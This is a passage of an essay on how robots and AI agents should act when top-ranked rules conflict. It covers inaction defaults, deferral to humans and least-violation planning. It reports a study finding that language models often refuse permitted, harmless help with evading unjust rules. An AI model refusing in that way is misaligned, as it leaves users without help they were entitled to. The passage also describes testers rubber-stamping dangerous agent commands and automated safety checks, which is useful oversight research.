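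Some root rules require action, however. In the October 2025 version, a root rule requires the model to try to follow all applicable instructions. This seldom causes trouble, because an instruction that conflicts with a higher one doesn't count as applicable. The 2026 release adds a harder case. Mowshowitz describes a new section that requires the model to actively support human oversight and flag any evidence that something has compromised it. A model can't meet the requirement to flag evidence by doing nothing. If the evidence contains someone's private information, inaction protects that person's privacy but leaves the problem unreported.

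When one rule requires an act and another forbids it, doing nothing always obeys the prohibition. Defaulting to inaction therefore in effect ranks prohibitions above requirements within the top tier. OpenAI may well want that ranking, but it doesn't help when two requirements conflict, because a model that does nothing then breaks both.

It is also uncertain how directly the rule affects what models do. In both 2025 versions, the rule appears in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers and which comes before the direct instructions to the model.

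### A chat assistant and an agent in mid-task

When a chat assistant declines to write something, little usually changes. The user can rephrase the request or go elsewhere, and the company can correct a mistaken refusal in the next version. Inaction usually does little harm here because it is nearly always reversible, but someone who asks what to do about an overdose may not have time to rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

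An agent that stops in the middle of a task can break a rule by stopping. For example, an agent moving a hospital's prescriptions from an old database to a new one may have deleted a batch from the old database, but not yet written it to the new one, when it finds that the next step would break a privacy rule. Stopping there would break a safety rule, because the records would be incomplete and nurses on the evening shift would find no prescriptions for some of their patients. The agent would have to take further steps either to finish the transfer or to undo it.

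OpenAI recognised part of this problem in October 2025, when it added a warning that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to reverse. It left the inaction rule from the February version unchanged. OpenAI summarises its guidance for agents as minimising irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the goal, avoiding bad surprises and favouring approaches the agent can undo, while still getting the job done. This is better advice for the database agent than "do nothing", because avoiding lasting damage often requires a further action.

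According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 release moved the section on side effects from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. If the inaction rule is still at root, it outranks the advice an agent would use to recognize when stopping is dangerous. An agent designer could avoid this by replacing "default to inaction" with something like "bring the task to a state that a person can safely take over, then stop". Someone would have to define that state for each kind of task, as engineers must define a safe condition for a car.

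### What refusal costs users

Even for a chat assistant, the harm from inaction can accumulate, and it is easy to overlook because it falls on the user. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) measures how often models refuse to help people get around rules that don't deserve obedience. A language model wrote 1,290 requests for help in evading rules made by governments, employers, landlords, schools and others. In some, the rule-maker has no authority over the user. In others, the rule is unfair, or fair but unfairly applied, or the user has a compelling reason to break it. One user is a journalist under authoritarian censorship. A control group of requests concerns fair rules, which a model should not help anyone evade. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule, or where the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave a separate reason to refuse.

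The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and another model classified the responses. A response counted as help only if it contained advice the user could act on. Sympathy, general information and suggestions to see a lawyer did not count.

| Requests | Responses with usable help |
|---|---|
| Rule does not deserve compliance | 24.6% |
| Rule is fair (control) | 4.2% |

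In other words, users got no usable help in 14,650 of 19,430 responses about rules that didn't deserve compliance. Dangerous content explains only part of this. Where a check found that helping required no dangerous knowledge, models still failed to help 59.6 percent of the time. Nor did they simply overlook the problem with the rule, since they considered whether it deserved compliance in 57.5 percent of responses. (Human reviewers thought that the judging model overcounted this, but they agreed closely with it on which responses helped.)

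A model can refuse less often without judging better. Grok-4 helped in 58 percent of the cases where it should have, the highest rate, compared with 8 to 11 percent for the GPT-5.4 models. But Grok-4 also helped in a third of the control cases.

Pattison and colleagues did not test the inaction rule. The rules in their cases bind the users, not the models, and nothing suggests that the models saw two root-level rules in conflict. The study dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better. Some of the refusals may also be reasonable caution, because a real assistant usually can't check whether a landlord's policy is as unfair as the tenant claims. Still, the study makes it hard to see refusal as neutral, because an assistant that won't help a tenant get around a discriminatory rule leaves the tenant subject to it. The researchers also worry that people who once traded such advice on public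 forums will turn to assistants that withhold it, and that the public archive of that advice will stop growing.

### Inaction in the two ward cases

In the antidote case, doing nothing is the worst option. Giving the dose to A makes A much more likely to live and leaves B no worse off than doing nothing would, and the same is true in reverse if B gets the dose. Decision theorists would call inaction *dominated* because another option is better for at least one patient and worse for neither. Splitting the dose also dominates inaction, since both patients then have some chance of living.

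A designer can easily build in this check. Before the robot falls back on inaction, it compares how each affected person would fare if it did nothing with how they would fare under every other option. If some act helps someone and harms nobody, the robot needs a very good reason to do nothing. In the antidote case it has none, because no rule forbids giving an antidote to a patient who needs it.

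In the machine case, doing nothing is not dominated, because B can gain only if A loses. A hospital can reasonably prefer breaking the treatment rule to breaking the disconnection rule, though the doctors in Bremen who opposed the ban on ex-post triage would first want to know more about the two patients.

Here, "doing nothing" should mean continuing the treatments already under way and starting no change. If the robot also monitors the machine, answers its alarms and changes its filters, stopping all action would kill A as well. But continuing the faulty drip would be fatal, so the hospital needs an exception for treatments that have begun to do harm.

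### Doing harm and allowing it

People who favour inaction in the machine case usually rely on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Foot defended this distinction with two examples. In the first, one patient needs a massive dose of a scarce drug, and five others could each survive on a fifth of it. Foot thought it right to save the five. In the second, doctors could save several people by killing someone and making a serum from the body, which they clearly must not do. The numbers are similar, so they can't explain the difference. Foot's explanation is that our duty not to harm people is stricter than our duty to help them. Giving the drug to the five denies help to one person in order to help more, while making the serum means killing someone.

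The philosopher Warren Quinn offered a deeper reason in 1989, arguing that if others could rightly kill you whenever that would save more lives, your life would be the community's to use rather than your own. In the ward, this argument favours A, who can accept a place on the machine without fearing that the robot will take it away when someone else arrives.

James Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, argued that the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but as he enters the bathroom he sees the child slip, hit his head and go under, and he watches him drown. Jones only lets the child die, yet he seems no better than Smith. A natural reply is that one pair of cases can't show that the distinction never matters. It may still matter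 when comparing two doctors who are doing their best, even if it doesn't when both people have murderous motives.

In practice, it is also hard to classify disconnecting a machine as killing or letting die. Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) that the classification depends partly on who provides the help and whether it needs continuing effort. An intruder who switches off a patient's ventilator kills the patient, but a doctor who stops providing the same treatment may only be letting the patient die. If the hospital supplies A's machine and has to keep it running, moving it to B might count as withdrawing help from one patient to give it to another. The machine case would then look much more like the antidote case, and inaction would lose most of its advantage.

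The distinction may also matter less to whoever writes the rules. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule (2005) argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* that the distinction makes little sense for governments, because a government always chooses between policies. A hospital that programs a robot to stand still has likewise acted, months before anyone falls ill, and can't treat B's death as something it merely watched. This seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the two policies are equally good. Quinn's reason for leaving A connected, which concerns what others may do to A, applies to a policy as much as to a single act.

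Intuition alone is weak evidence that inaction is the safer fallback. People often judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful omission, and language models show the same tendency. A designer should therefore ask for reasons like Foot's or Quinn's before accepting inaction.

### German law on killing and failing to save

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a strict version of the distinction on February 15, 2006, when it declared a provision of the Aviation Security Act void. The provision let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the attackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The Court held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons for this purpose. It also held that shooting down a plane with innocent people aboard would use their deaths as a means of saving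 others, and so violate their right to life and human dignity.

Supporters of the law had argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The Court answered that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be, and that people on the ground can rarely be sure what is happening on board. The state also has a duty to protect those on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means. If only the attackers were aboard, shooting down the plane would not violate human dignity.

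This goes further than a defence of inaction in the machine case needs to. Leaving A connected saves A, whereas holding fire would have saved nobody, assuming the passengers were doomed. But the Court was judging a statute, and it left open whether a pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime. A designer who writes a rule for disconnecting patients is closer to parliament's position than to the pilot's, because the rule authorises in advance the deaths of people who have not yet been identified.

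None of this supports inaction when the alternative is a rescue that harms nobody. German criminal lawyers have a separate doctrine for colliding duties. Someone who has two equally weighty duties to act and can fulfil only one acts lawfully by fulfilling either. The textbook case is a father who can save only one of his two drowning children. On the prevailing view, he does no legal wrong to the child he leaves, though a minority hold that he does wrong but is excused. A father who saves neither cannot use this defence.

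The result changes when a duty to act conflicts with a duty to refrain. The person may then act only under the general defence of necessity in section 34 of the German Criminal Code, which requires the interest they protect to substantially outweigh the one they harm. German courts do not weigh lives against each other, so on the traditional view the duty to refrain prevails.

For a doctor in the robot's place, the doctrine would give the following results.

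| Case | Colliding duties | What the doctor may do |
|---|---|---|
| Antidote | To treat A and to treat B | Treat either, but not stand by |
| Machine | Not to disconnect A and to treat B | Leave A connected |

Standing by in the antidote case could even be criminal homicide. Under section 13 of the Criminal Code, someone with a special duty to prevent a death, as a doctor has towards a patient, can be liable for failing to prevent it much as if they had caused it. Some criminal lawyers dispute the result in the machine case on grounds like McMahan's. They think keeping A alive on the machine counts as continuing treatment, so the doctor has two duties to act and may choose between them. This disagreement matters again now that the statutory ban on ex-post triage is void.

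### The robot that saved neither

An agent can also end up saving nobody without following any rule of inaction. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simple version of Asimov's First Law. Other robots stood in for people and rolled towards a hole in the floor. Every half second, the rescuer simulated about thirty possible next moves, predicted whether each would keep the "person" out of the hole, and used those predictions to choose a move. When only one "person" was in danger, the rescuer left its own route and intercepted it.

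The researchers then ran 33 trials in which they sent two people towards the hole at once. The rescuer had time to save at least one of them.

| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| Saved both | 3 |
| Saved one | 16 |
| Saved neither | 14 |

In videos of the failures, the robot started towards one person, detected the other, turned, and lost the time it needed to reach either. It made 22 rescues across all 33 trials. A robot that picked one person at the start and always reached them would have made at least 33.

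The rescuer had no reason to prefer either person and nothing held it to its earlier choice, so a slight change in position could reverse its decision. To prevent this, the robot should keep its choice unless the alternative becomes better by a set margin or the chosen rescue becomes impossible. The ward robot needs the same rule. If its estimates for A and B were close and changed with each reading, it could roll back and forth between the beds until the ten minutes ran out. The margin must be small enough that the robot still switches to B if a blood test shows that the antidote can't help A. The robot should also have a latest time by which it must start giving the dose.

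## Deferring to a human as the fallback

The ward robot has up to ten minutes before it must give the dose, and it could use that time to find a person to make the choice. Many machines already have this fallback. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do. Whether asking helps in a dilemma depends on what the person can add.

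### Knowledge, options and authority

A person may know more than the machine, have options it lacks, or have the authority to decide. Knowledge or new options can remove the conflict, but if the person has only authority, every available action still breaks a top-ranked rule.

In a prohibition dilemma, no option scores zero on every top-tier rule, so every option breaks at least one. If a doctor knows that A swallowed a different poison, the doctor can correct the robot's scores, and the conflict came only from the robot's mistaken beliefs. A doctor with a second dose adds an option that breaks no top-tier rule. If the doctor has only the authority to decide, the options and their scores stay the same, so deferring changes who decides but the choice still breaks a rule.

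The faulty painkiller drip is only an apparent exception, because a doctor's order would give the robot a new option. The rule forbids ending treatment without an order, so once a doctor gave one, the robot could stop the drip without breaking a rule.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that a human can do no better than a robot when no choice is right. Even when a right choice exists, both may lack the information to recognise it, and asking a person then helps only if that person knows more.

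A machine can also ask a human for information and still make the decision itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's robotaxis put specific questions to remote helpers and can use or reject the advice. But a car that asks because it is unsure may not recognise a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote helper gave it incorrect information.

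If the doctor contributes only authority, expected deaths can't fall below 1.1, the figure for treating A. If the doctor would choose B with probability *s*, the figure is 1.1 + 0.3*s*. So by the robot's estimates, deferring for this reason cannot save lives. A hospital may still want it, because a doctor can explain the choice to both families and answer for it. But while a second dose would have to arrive within ten minutes, the people in charge of the ward can decide whom the robot should treat months earlier, when they have time to consult others. The case for asking at the bedside is strongest when the facts differ from anything they foresaw.

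### What waiting costs

In the original example, no doctor could arrive in time. Suppose instead that, with probability *p*, a doctor answers in time and brings a second dose. Both patients then get a full dose, and expected deaths fall to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. If nobody answers and the robot only waits, expected deaths are 2.

If the robot only calls, the expected number of deaths is 0.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 1.5*p*. Only calling is better than treating A at once if *p* is greater than 0.6, and not otherwise. If the robot calls, waits until the deadline and then treats A if nobody has come, the expected number of deaths is 0.5*p* + 1.1(1 − *p*), or 1.1 − 0.6*p*.

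| Policy | Expected deaths | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat A at once, call nobody | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Call and only wait | 2 − 1.5*p* | 1.70 | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| Call, wait, then treat A | 1.1 − 0.6*p* | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The last policy beats the other two whenever *p* is between 0 and 1, so the robot can choose it without a good estimate of *p*. Calling a human is dangerous only if the robot has no plan for what to do when the human doesn't answer.

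This result assumes that waiting during the ten minutes does no harm. If waiting added *d* expected deaths whether or not the doctor came, waiting would be better than treating A at once, without calling, only if 0.6*p* were greater than *d*. If *d* were 0.12, for example, *p* would have to exceed 0.2.

However, the robot can treat A immediately with the dose it has and call for another for B. Expected deaths are again 1.1 − 0.6*p*, and A avoids any risk from the delay. Holding the dose makes sense only if the answer might change who should get it.

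A blood test could do that by showing that the antidote won't work on A. Suppose A's 10 percent risk of dying after treatment comes entirely from this possibility. In those cases, switching the dose to B would cut expected deaths from 2 to 1.4, so the test would prevent 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 deaths on average. A second dose would prevent ten times as many. A fairly small harm from delay could therefore make it wrong to wait for the test without making it wrong to call for a second dose.

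### Whom to call

The robot should call whoever can supply what is missing. A pharmacist may be more likely than a senior doctor to have a second dose, the laboratory may know about the poison, and perhaps only the doctor in charge has the authority to choose between patients.

Calling several people makes it more likely that a dose arrives in time. If two people would each bring one in time with independent probability 0.4, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Expected deaths under the last policy fall from 0.86 with one call to about 0.72 with two.

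Requests for human help may not arrive independently, because a single event can put many machines in difficulty at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

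Two months later, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That works only if few cars need help at once. The company also reported that a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a helper in the United States, but a car still has to wait if every helper is busy.

Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or during a fire. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so they could proceed more decisively.

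A hospital could have the same problem if a contaminated meal poisoned a dozen people. Every robot would call the same few doctors, and an estimate of *p* based on ordinary days would be far too high.

### What to tell them

The person needs to know that there are two patients and one dose, what each patient's chances are, when the dose stops working, and what the robot will do if it gets no reply. Leaving out a crucial fact can be worse than not asking. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made a partial meltdown worse in 1979. The automated system had a reading of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, but the control room did not display it. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps.

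The wording of the request may matter too, because people can get into the habit of approving whatever a machine proposes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them. The 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence of such a habit by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe.

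Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent on coding tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

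The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its automated check, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. OpenAI had warned in the October 2025 Model Spec that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything.

A doctor who approves fifty lunch trays and bed changes in a shift may approve "Give the dose to A?" just as quickly. The robot should therefore not send routine requests to the people it calls in emergencies. Asking "A or B?" would probably also work better than asking for a yes, though Anthropic's experiment did not test that.

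### How long to wait

Research on automated driving offers the most evidence about how quickly people can take over from a machine. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, then asks the driver to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It cites an analysis in which average takeover times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Some drivers take far longer than average, so a system that allows only the average time will leave them too little.

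The studies in the review recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. On average, this leaves 6 seconds after the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, more than twice the time the driver takes to begin. More time isn't always better, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

A driver can react quickly without understanding the situation. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that an alert can attract a driver's attention but leave too little time to work out what is happening, and that faster responses can come with smaller safety margins.

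Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined real-road recordings of drivers who were supervising assistance systems and usually took over without being asked. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it. The danger therefore often keeps growing after a person takes over, but this doesn't prove that the handovers made driving more dangerous, because the gap was already closing and the system might have done worse.

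A doctor will take much longer to choose between two patients than a driver takes to brake. Suppose the robot needs one minute to give the dose, and the doctor needs three to hear the facts and decide. The doctor must then answer the phone by the sixth minute. A hospital should base the three-minute estimate on how long its slower doctors take, and test it in drills. After the sixth minute, the robot should stop asking for a decision but keep asking for a second dose while one could still help.

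### What to do meanwhile, and on silence

While it waits, the robot should prepare the dose, stay within reach of both patients and avoid anything that would prevent it from following a likely answer. If the robot needs only another dose, it should treat A straight away.

Existing systems mostly stop when no human responds. OpenAI requires every autonomous task its models carry out to have a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope for the work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that stops and asks a person once an automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the program ends. Several driverless-car companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach a helper in time. This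 assumes that a car can find a safe place to stop without help.

These are all forms of inaction, and they suit tasks that a person can safely resume later. On the ward, a robot that stopped when nobody answered would be following the 2 − 1.5*p* policy, which is the worst in the table unless *p* is above 0.6. It should treat A instead. In the machine case, a robot that gets no reply would leave A connected unless the hospital had already decided otherwise. In both cases, the robot should log that nobody answered and that it followed the hospital's standing policy, so nobody later mistakes silence for a doctor's consent.

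### Who takes the blame

Deferral can also make someone responsible for an outcome they had little chance to change. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who were more used to monitoring than flying, had a little over four minutes before the crash and responded wrongly. American news reports concentrated on their mistakes, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any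 failure after that is officially the pilot's.

The driver supervising a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was in a similar position. The software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

Elish objects that attention falls on the last person to touch the controls rather than on the people who designed the handover, but doesn't claim that the operators were blameless. The pilots had enough information to recover, and the Uber driver may have been watching a video. Operators don't always get the blame, though. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to a software error. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and the public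 learned of the accidents only after months of investigation.

A doctor who gets a call in the ninth minute, with no second dose and no new information, could easily become a moral crumple zone. The hospital's records would show that a doctor chose A, and B's family would ask the doctor why. The robot should therefore log when it called, what it told the doctor and how much time was left. If the doctor had no realistic chance to change the outcome, the hospital should count the decision as its own.

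People may also shift blame in the other direction, onto machines. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), 149 people solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or those of a substitute would decide another participant's pay. The substitute was another person for some and, for the rest, an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. Participants could then raise or cut the pay of whoever had chosen for them by up to 40 units (4 euros), depending on what that person chose and whether the answer was right. The average adjustments after a wrong answer were as follows.

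| Possible substitute | Chooser used own answers | Chooser delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| Algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 |

People who delegated to the algorithm were treated significantly more leniently than those who failed in person (*p*-value 0.041), while delegating to another person made no significant difference. This is fairly weak evidence that delegating to a machine deflects blame better than delegating to a person, because one effect can be significant and the other not without the two effects differing significantly from each other.

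Feier and colleagues measured how others treated people who delegated, not how guilty the delegators felt. Their experiment therefore did not directly test their conclusion that people can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines. It also did not find that people used machines to escape blame. When the substitute was an algorithm, 56.2 percent delegated, compared with 46.1 percent when it was a person, but the difference was not significant. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles themselves.

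The two kinds of blame-shifting are compatible because they concern different people. Feier and colleagues studied the person who hands a task to a machine, while Elish studied the operator nearest the machine when it fails. A hospital's managers could benefit from both by blaming the robot when it acts alone and the doctor when the robot calls for help. To prevent this, the hospital can, before the robot starts work, name the people who approved its policy and hold them responsible for both patients' treatment, whether or not a doctor answers the robot's call.

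## Choosing the least violation

If nobody answers the robot's call, or a doctor answers but has no second dose and no new information, the robot still has to act. Under least violation, it chooses the option that breaks its rules least, by a stated measure. Engineers have developed methods for doing this in cars, aircraft and small robots, and these settle most conflicts between rules of different rank. When the conflicting rules have the same rank, the designer also has to decide how to combine the violations. In the antidote case, one reasonable way of combining them leads the robot to treat A, and another leads it to split the dose.

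### Breaking traffic rules to finish a trip

If an obstacle blocks its lane, a self-driving car may have to drive on the wrong side of the road for a while to reach its destination. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) describes a program for such cases that looks for a route to the destination that breaks the rules as little as possible. If several routes do equally well, it takes the fastest.

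The program scores a route on a rule by calculating how much of the route one would have to cut for the rest to comply. The penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road therefore grows with the time spent there, while the penalty for crossing a line is fixed. The researchers sorted four rules into three classes in their simulations.

| Class | Rule | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Stay off the sidewalk | 1 per unit of time |
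| Middle | Do not cross a solid centre line | 1 per crossing |
| Lowest | Drive in the correct direction | 1 per unit of time |
| Lowest | Do not cross a dotted centre line | 10 per crossing |

The program adds up the penalties within each class and applies lexical priority between classes, so a lower class matters only when routes tie in every higher one. In one simulation it first found a route that scored 0, 2 and 48.1 in the three classes, and later one that scored 0, 1 and 25.17. The later route was better because it crossed a solid line only once, which gave it the lower second score.

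Adding penalties within a class requires an exchange rate. Here, crossing a dotted line once is as bad as spending ten units of time on the wrong side of the road. When two obstacles stood in the car's lane, the car stayed on the wrong side until it had passed both, because this scored 84.1 and returning to its own lane between them would have scored 87.4, which is worse. The margin is so small that a somewhat lower penalty for crossing would probably have reversed the choice.

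The researchers also tried the program on a self-driving golf cart in Singapore, which overtook a stalled car by using the oncoming lane.

This method needs changes before it can handle a top-tier dilemma. The program treats reaching the destination as a requirement, so the task in effect outranks every rule. A ward robot built this way would break the treatment rule if that were the only way to deliver lunch. The program also discards any route that hits an obstacle instead of scoring the collision, so it would find no route if every route hit something.

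Searching also takes time. In another simulation, the best route found after 60 seconds scored 28.3 in the lowest class. After 120 seconds, the program had found a much longer route that scored 1.6. An agent that has to act quickly can choose only the least violation it has found so far.

### Proving that an agent picks the least bad plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, wrote an agent that ranks ethical concerns and uses the ranking to choose between plans. They proved that it always chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. The agent is known as ETHAN, and its main example is an aircraft with no crew. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, gives three conditions, any of which makes one plan worse than another:

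- It violates a concern and the other plan violates none.
- The worst concern that it alone violates is more serious than the worst that the other plan alone violates.
- Those two concerns are equally serious, but it violates more concerns in total.

In one airport scenario, the aircraft risks hitting a manned aircraft if it continues. Turning either way will damage it. If it turns right, it may also hit people, and if it turns left, it will also damage some airport equipment. ETHAN turns left.

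The proof uses model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. The researchers gave ETHAN unnamed plans with every combination of violated concerns and checked its choice each time. They also checked an emergency landing, which *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes in more detail. In the ranking, harm to people is worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The possible landing sites were an empty field, a field with power lines, a field with people in it and an empty public road. With every combination of available sites, the aircraft landed on the road only when there was no empty field.

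ETHAN therefore chooses a plan that violates a concern only when every other plan is at least as bad. A hospital would want the same guarantee for the ward robot, but the guarantee covers only the comparison between plans. It doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are true or that the ranking is good.

Dennis and Fisher give the example of a smart-home program that ruled out an evacuation during a fire at night because of a harmless-looking score. The program followed the principle of double effect, which among other things forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Its designers had scored having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity, and having everyone safe at +10. People needed the lights to see their way out, so turning them on counted as a bad means to a good end. This program did not use least violation, but a poorly chosen score can mislead a least-violation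 agent just as easily.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the decision program of the rescue robot that often saved neither of two people heading for a hole, and ran the new version on a five-by-five grid. They proved that the program lets a person fall only if every other action would have the same result. They could not prove that nobody ever falls, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

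This program ranks people above robots, and it adds up the harm to everyone in the same category. The scores suggested in the robot's original design were 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. With those scores, two collisions count as less harm than one fall, and three count as more. Whoever chose the scores therefore decided how many collisions it is worth causing to prevent one fall.

### Rulebooks and the unavoidable collision

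In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues dropped the idea that some outcomes are infeasible. They point out that sometimes every possible outcome is "catastrophically bad" and a car still has to pick one. A rulebook therefore scores a collision like any other violation. Progress towards the destination is also a rule, ranked near the bottom of the hierarchy so that the car will not hit someone in order to arrive on time.

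How violations are measured matters most when the agent cannot comply. Suppose a car has to exceed the speed limit for a moment. If any speeding scores 1, slowing down again does not lower the score. If the score is the time spent above the limit, the car will keep that time short, and multiplying the time by the excess speed also discourages going far above the limit. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking lowers the score even when the car can't avoid the crash.

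One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule. When all the rules have the same rank, doing better on one can't make up for doing worse on another, so the outcome must do at least as well as the other on every rule.

To test the approach, the researchers gave the planning software false input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop (9.5² ÷ 7) and could not avoid a collision.

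With a single collision rule that scored impact speed, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that someone else caused. With this ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against traffic.

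Under the second rulebook, the vehicle must choose a faster crash if that avoids blame. Because the priority is lexical, this holds however large the difference in speed. Censi and colleagues think regulators, not engineers, should set priorities for safety and liability, after public debate. The example supports this view because the choice affects the people in all three vehicles.

### Why equal ranks are hard to avoid

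The company's software used about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups. That is roughly 17 rules per group, so some rules in the same group will conflict.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) identifies a conflict of this kind in Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook tells drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle. Another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. A driver who meets a badly parked car beside such a line may be unable to obey both rules.

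Censi and colleagues tested a similar pair of rules. The car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed with less room when lane keeping ranked higher. If neither rule ranked above the other, the rulebook would not determine which route was better.

A designer can complete a rulebook by ranking two unranked rules, by merging equal-ranked rules into one, or by adding a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. However, a new rule at the bottom can't settle a conflict in which each option breaks a different top-tier rule. If the hospital has no reason to rank either A's claim or B's above the other, it has to merge the two.

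### When outcomes are uncertain

The robot has only the probabilities that A and B will die, so it must score risks as well as outcomes. In March 2026 Wongpiromsarn extended rulebooks to do this. The designer gives each rule a risk measure ρ, which turns the range of possible violations into a single number, and a threshold γ, the highest acceptable value of that number. An option's score on the rule is max(ρ − γ, 0), so any risk up to the threshold counts as full compliance.

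In the paper's example, a car travelling at 15 metres a second is about to pass pedestrians on the sidewalk. If the car slows down, a pedestrian may think it is giving way and step into the road. The rule against hitting pedestrians ranks highest, and its score is the square of the speed at impact.

| What the car does | Chance that someone steps out | Expected score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
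| Keeps its speed | 0.001 | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slows gently | 0.01 | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brakes to a stop | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its speed and moves over by a metre | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

By expected score, slowing gently is worse than keeping the same speed, because someone is ten times as likely to step out. By worst-case score it is better. Lane keeping ranks second, with traffic flow and passenger comfort below it, and any of the four options can come out best:

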